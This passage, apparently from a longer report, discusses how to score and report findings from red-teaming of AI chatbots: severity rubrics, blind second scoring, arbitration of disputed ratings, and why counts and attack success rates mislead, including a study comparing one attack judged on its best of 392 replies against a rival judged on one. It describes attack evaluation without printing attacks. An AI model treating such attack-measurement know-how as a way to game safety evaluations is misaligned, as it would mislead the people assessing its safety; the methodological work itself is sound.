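Six measures can help, though the evidence for most of them is indirect.

**Anchored examples.** Written definitions of severity levels help only if testers read them. In the CVSS survey, 77% of participants used an online calculator while scoring, but only about a quarter used the official documentation, and 30% had never read it. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. Years of experience made no measurable difference, and neither did the official courses, though very few people had taken one. The documentation may not have caused the better results, since careful people may both read more and score better. Even so, the finding is a good reason to print each level, with an example, beside the box where the tester enters it.

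The form should also hide the overall band until the tester has locked in her levels. One CVSS user admitted choosing "physical" access arbitrarily to force a low score, which is easy when the calculator updates the score with every click.

In a practice round before testing, everyone rates the same ten invented findings without discussion and then compares answers. The organiser rewrites the definition of any severity level the group disagrees on and talks to anyone who is consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. *Anecdoctoring* didn't test a practice round, but the results from its Indian sample suggest that one could quickly remove a large disagreement. In a long exercise, testers should rate a few of the invented findings again halfway through, because the CVSS users' ratings changed over time.

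STAR's raters could tick a box marked "I'm not sure about this rating", and Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting crowdworkers flag attacks that need specialist knowledge to judge. A useful form would have separate boxes for these, so that the organiser can answer doubts about the rubric and a specialist, such as a chemist, can answer doubts about the subject. Neither box will catch a rater who is confidently wrong, for example because an invented fact seemed plausible.

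In **blind second scoring**, a second person rates some of the findings from the evidence alone, without seeing the tester's scores, which might influence her. Scoring everything again would take a lot of time. STAR's participants spent 1,622 hours rating conversations and 1,614 hours producing them.

Having a second rater score only a sample takes less time, but the sample shouldn't be purely random. If testers rated 20 of 400 findings as critical, a random tenth would include only about two critical findings. The second rater could instead score all 20 and a random 40 of the other 380, which would take five hours at five minutes per finding. If she raises two of the 40 to critical, about 19 of the 380 may be underrated, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Findings that bypass the rubric should stay out of the sample.

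Reviewers who change a level should keep the original on record and explain the change, as testers do when they disagree with a calculated band. Weidinger and colleagues discovered the confusion over fictional stories from raters' written reasons. A log also shows whether nearly all of the developer's changes lower the level, which would be hard to notice one finding at a time.

STAR's arbitration step is a good model for appeals. If two raters were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The project kept all three ratings. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. That finding comes from reading the explanations, so it doesn't show that arbitration made the ratings more accurate.

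A tester may also need help making her case. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a 2024 DEF CON event where a panel that included staff from the model's developer judged reports of flaws, and ombudspeople helped participants discuss their submissions with the panel. For a paid exercise, at least one person hearing the appeal should be independent of the developer. Testers will rarely appeal against a score that is too high, so appeals alone would push scores up. The blind sample can catch scores that are too high as well as those that are too low.

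### Why totals mislead

Even if every score is right, a total can give a false impression of how safe a product is. Tech Coalition gives the example of a test that produces 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of one in two if there were 1,000 attempts but one in 20,000 if there were 10 million. The total also doesn't show severity, and 500 mildly rude replies are a smaller problem than five that could get someone killed.

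Dividing by the number of attempts helps, but the result still doesn't measure how likely a customer is to get a harmful reply, because testers are trying to cause failures and they repeat whatever works. Tech Coalition notes that manual red-teaming generally isn't meant to produce statistically representative results.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. Its researchers had judged one reply to each request for the rival, but for their own method they had generated 392 replies and judged the most promising one. With that many tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

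Some of the counted failures may not be failures. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous in the total, although most of its answers might be acceptable.

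A rising total of reported failures can be good news if testers have become better at finding faults or have started testing languages they used to ignore. Tech Coalition warns that judging companies by the number of failures they report may discourage thorough testing. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count can lower it by hiring fewer testers or giving them easier tasks.

To find out whether its chatbot has improved, the pharmacy should run a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions, with the same number of tries and the same raters. It can report newly discovered faults separately, by severity, with the number of attempts and any change in the testers' methods. Suppose the fixed tests produce 30 high-severity failures on the old version and 12 on the new one, while a larger team finds 40 new faults elsewhere. The total rises from 30 to 52, even though the chatbot did better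 on the tests that were run on both versions.
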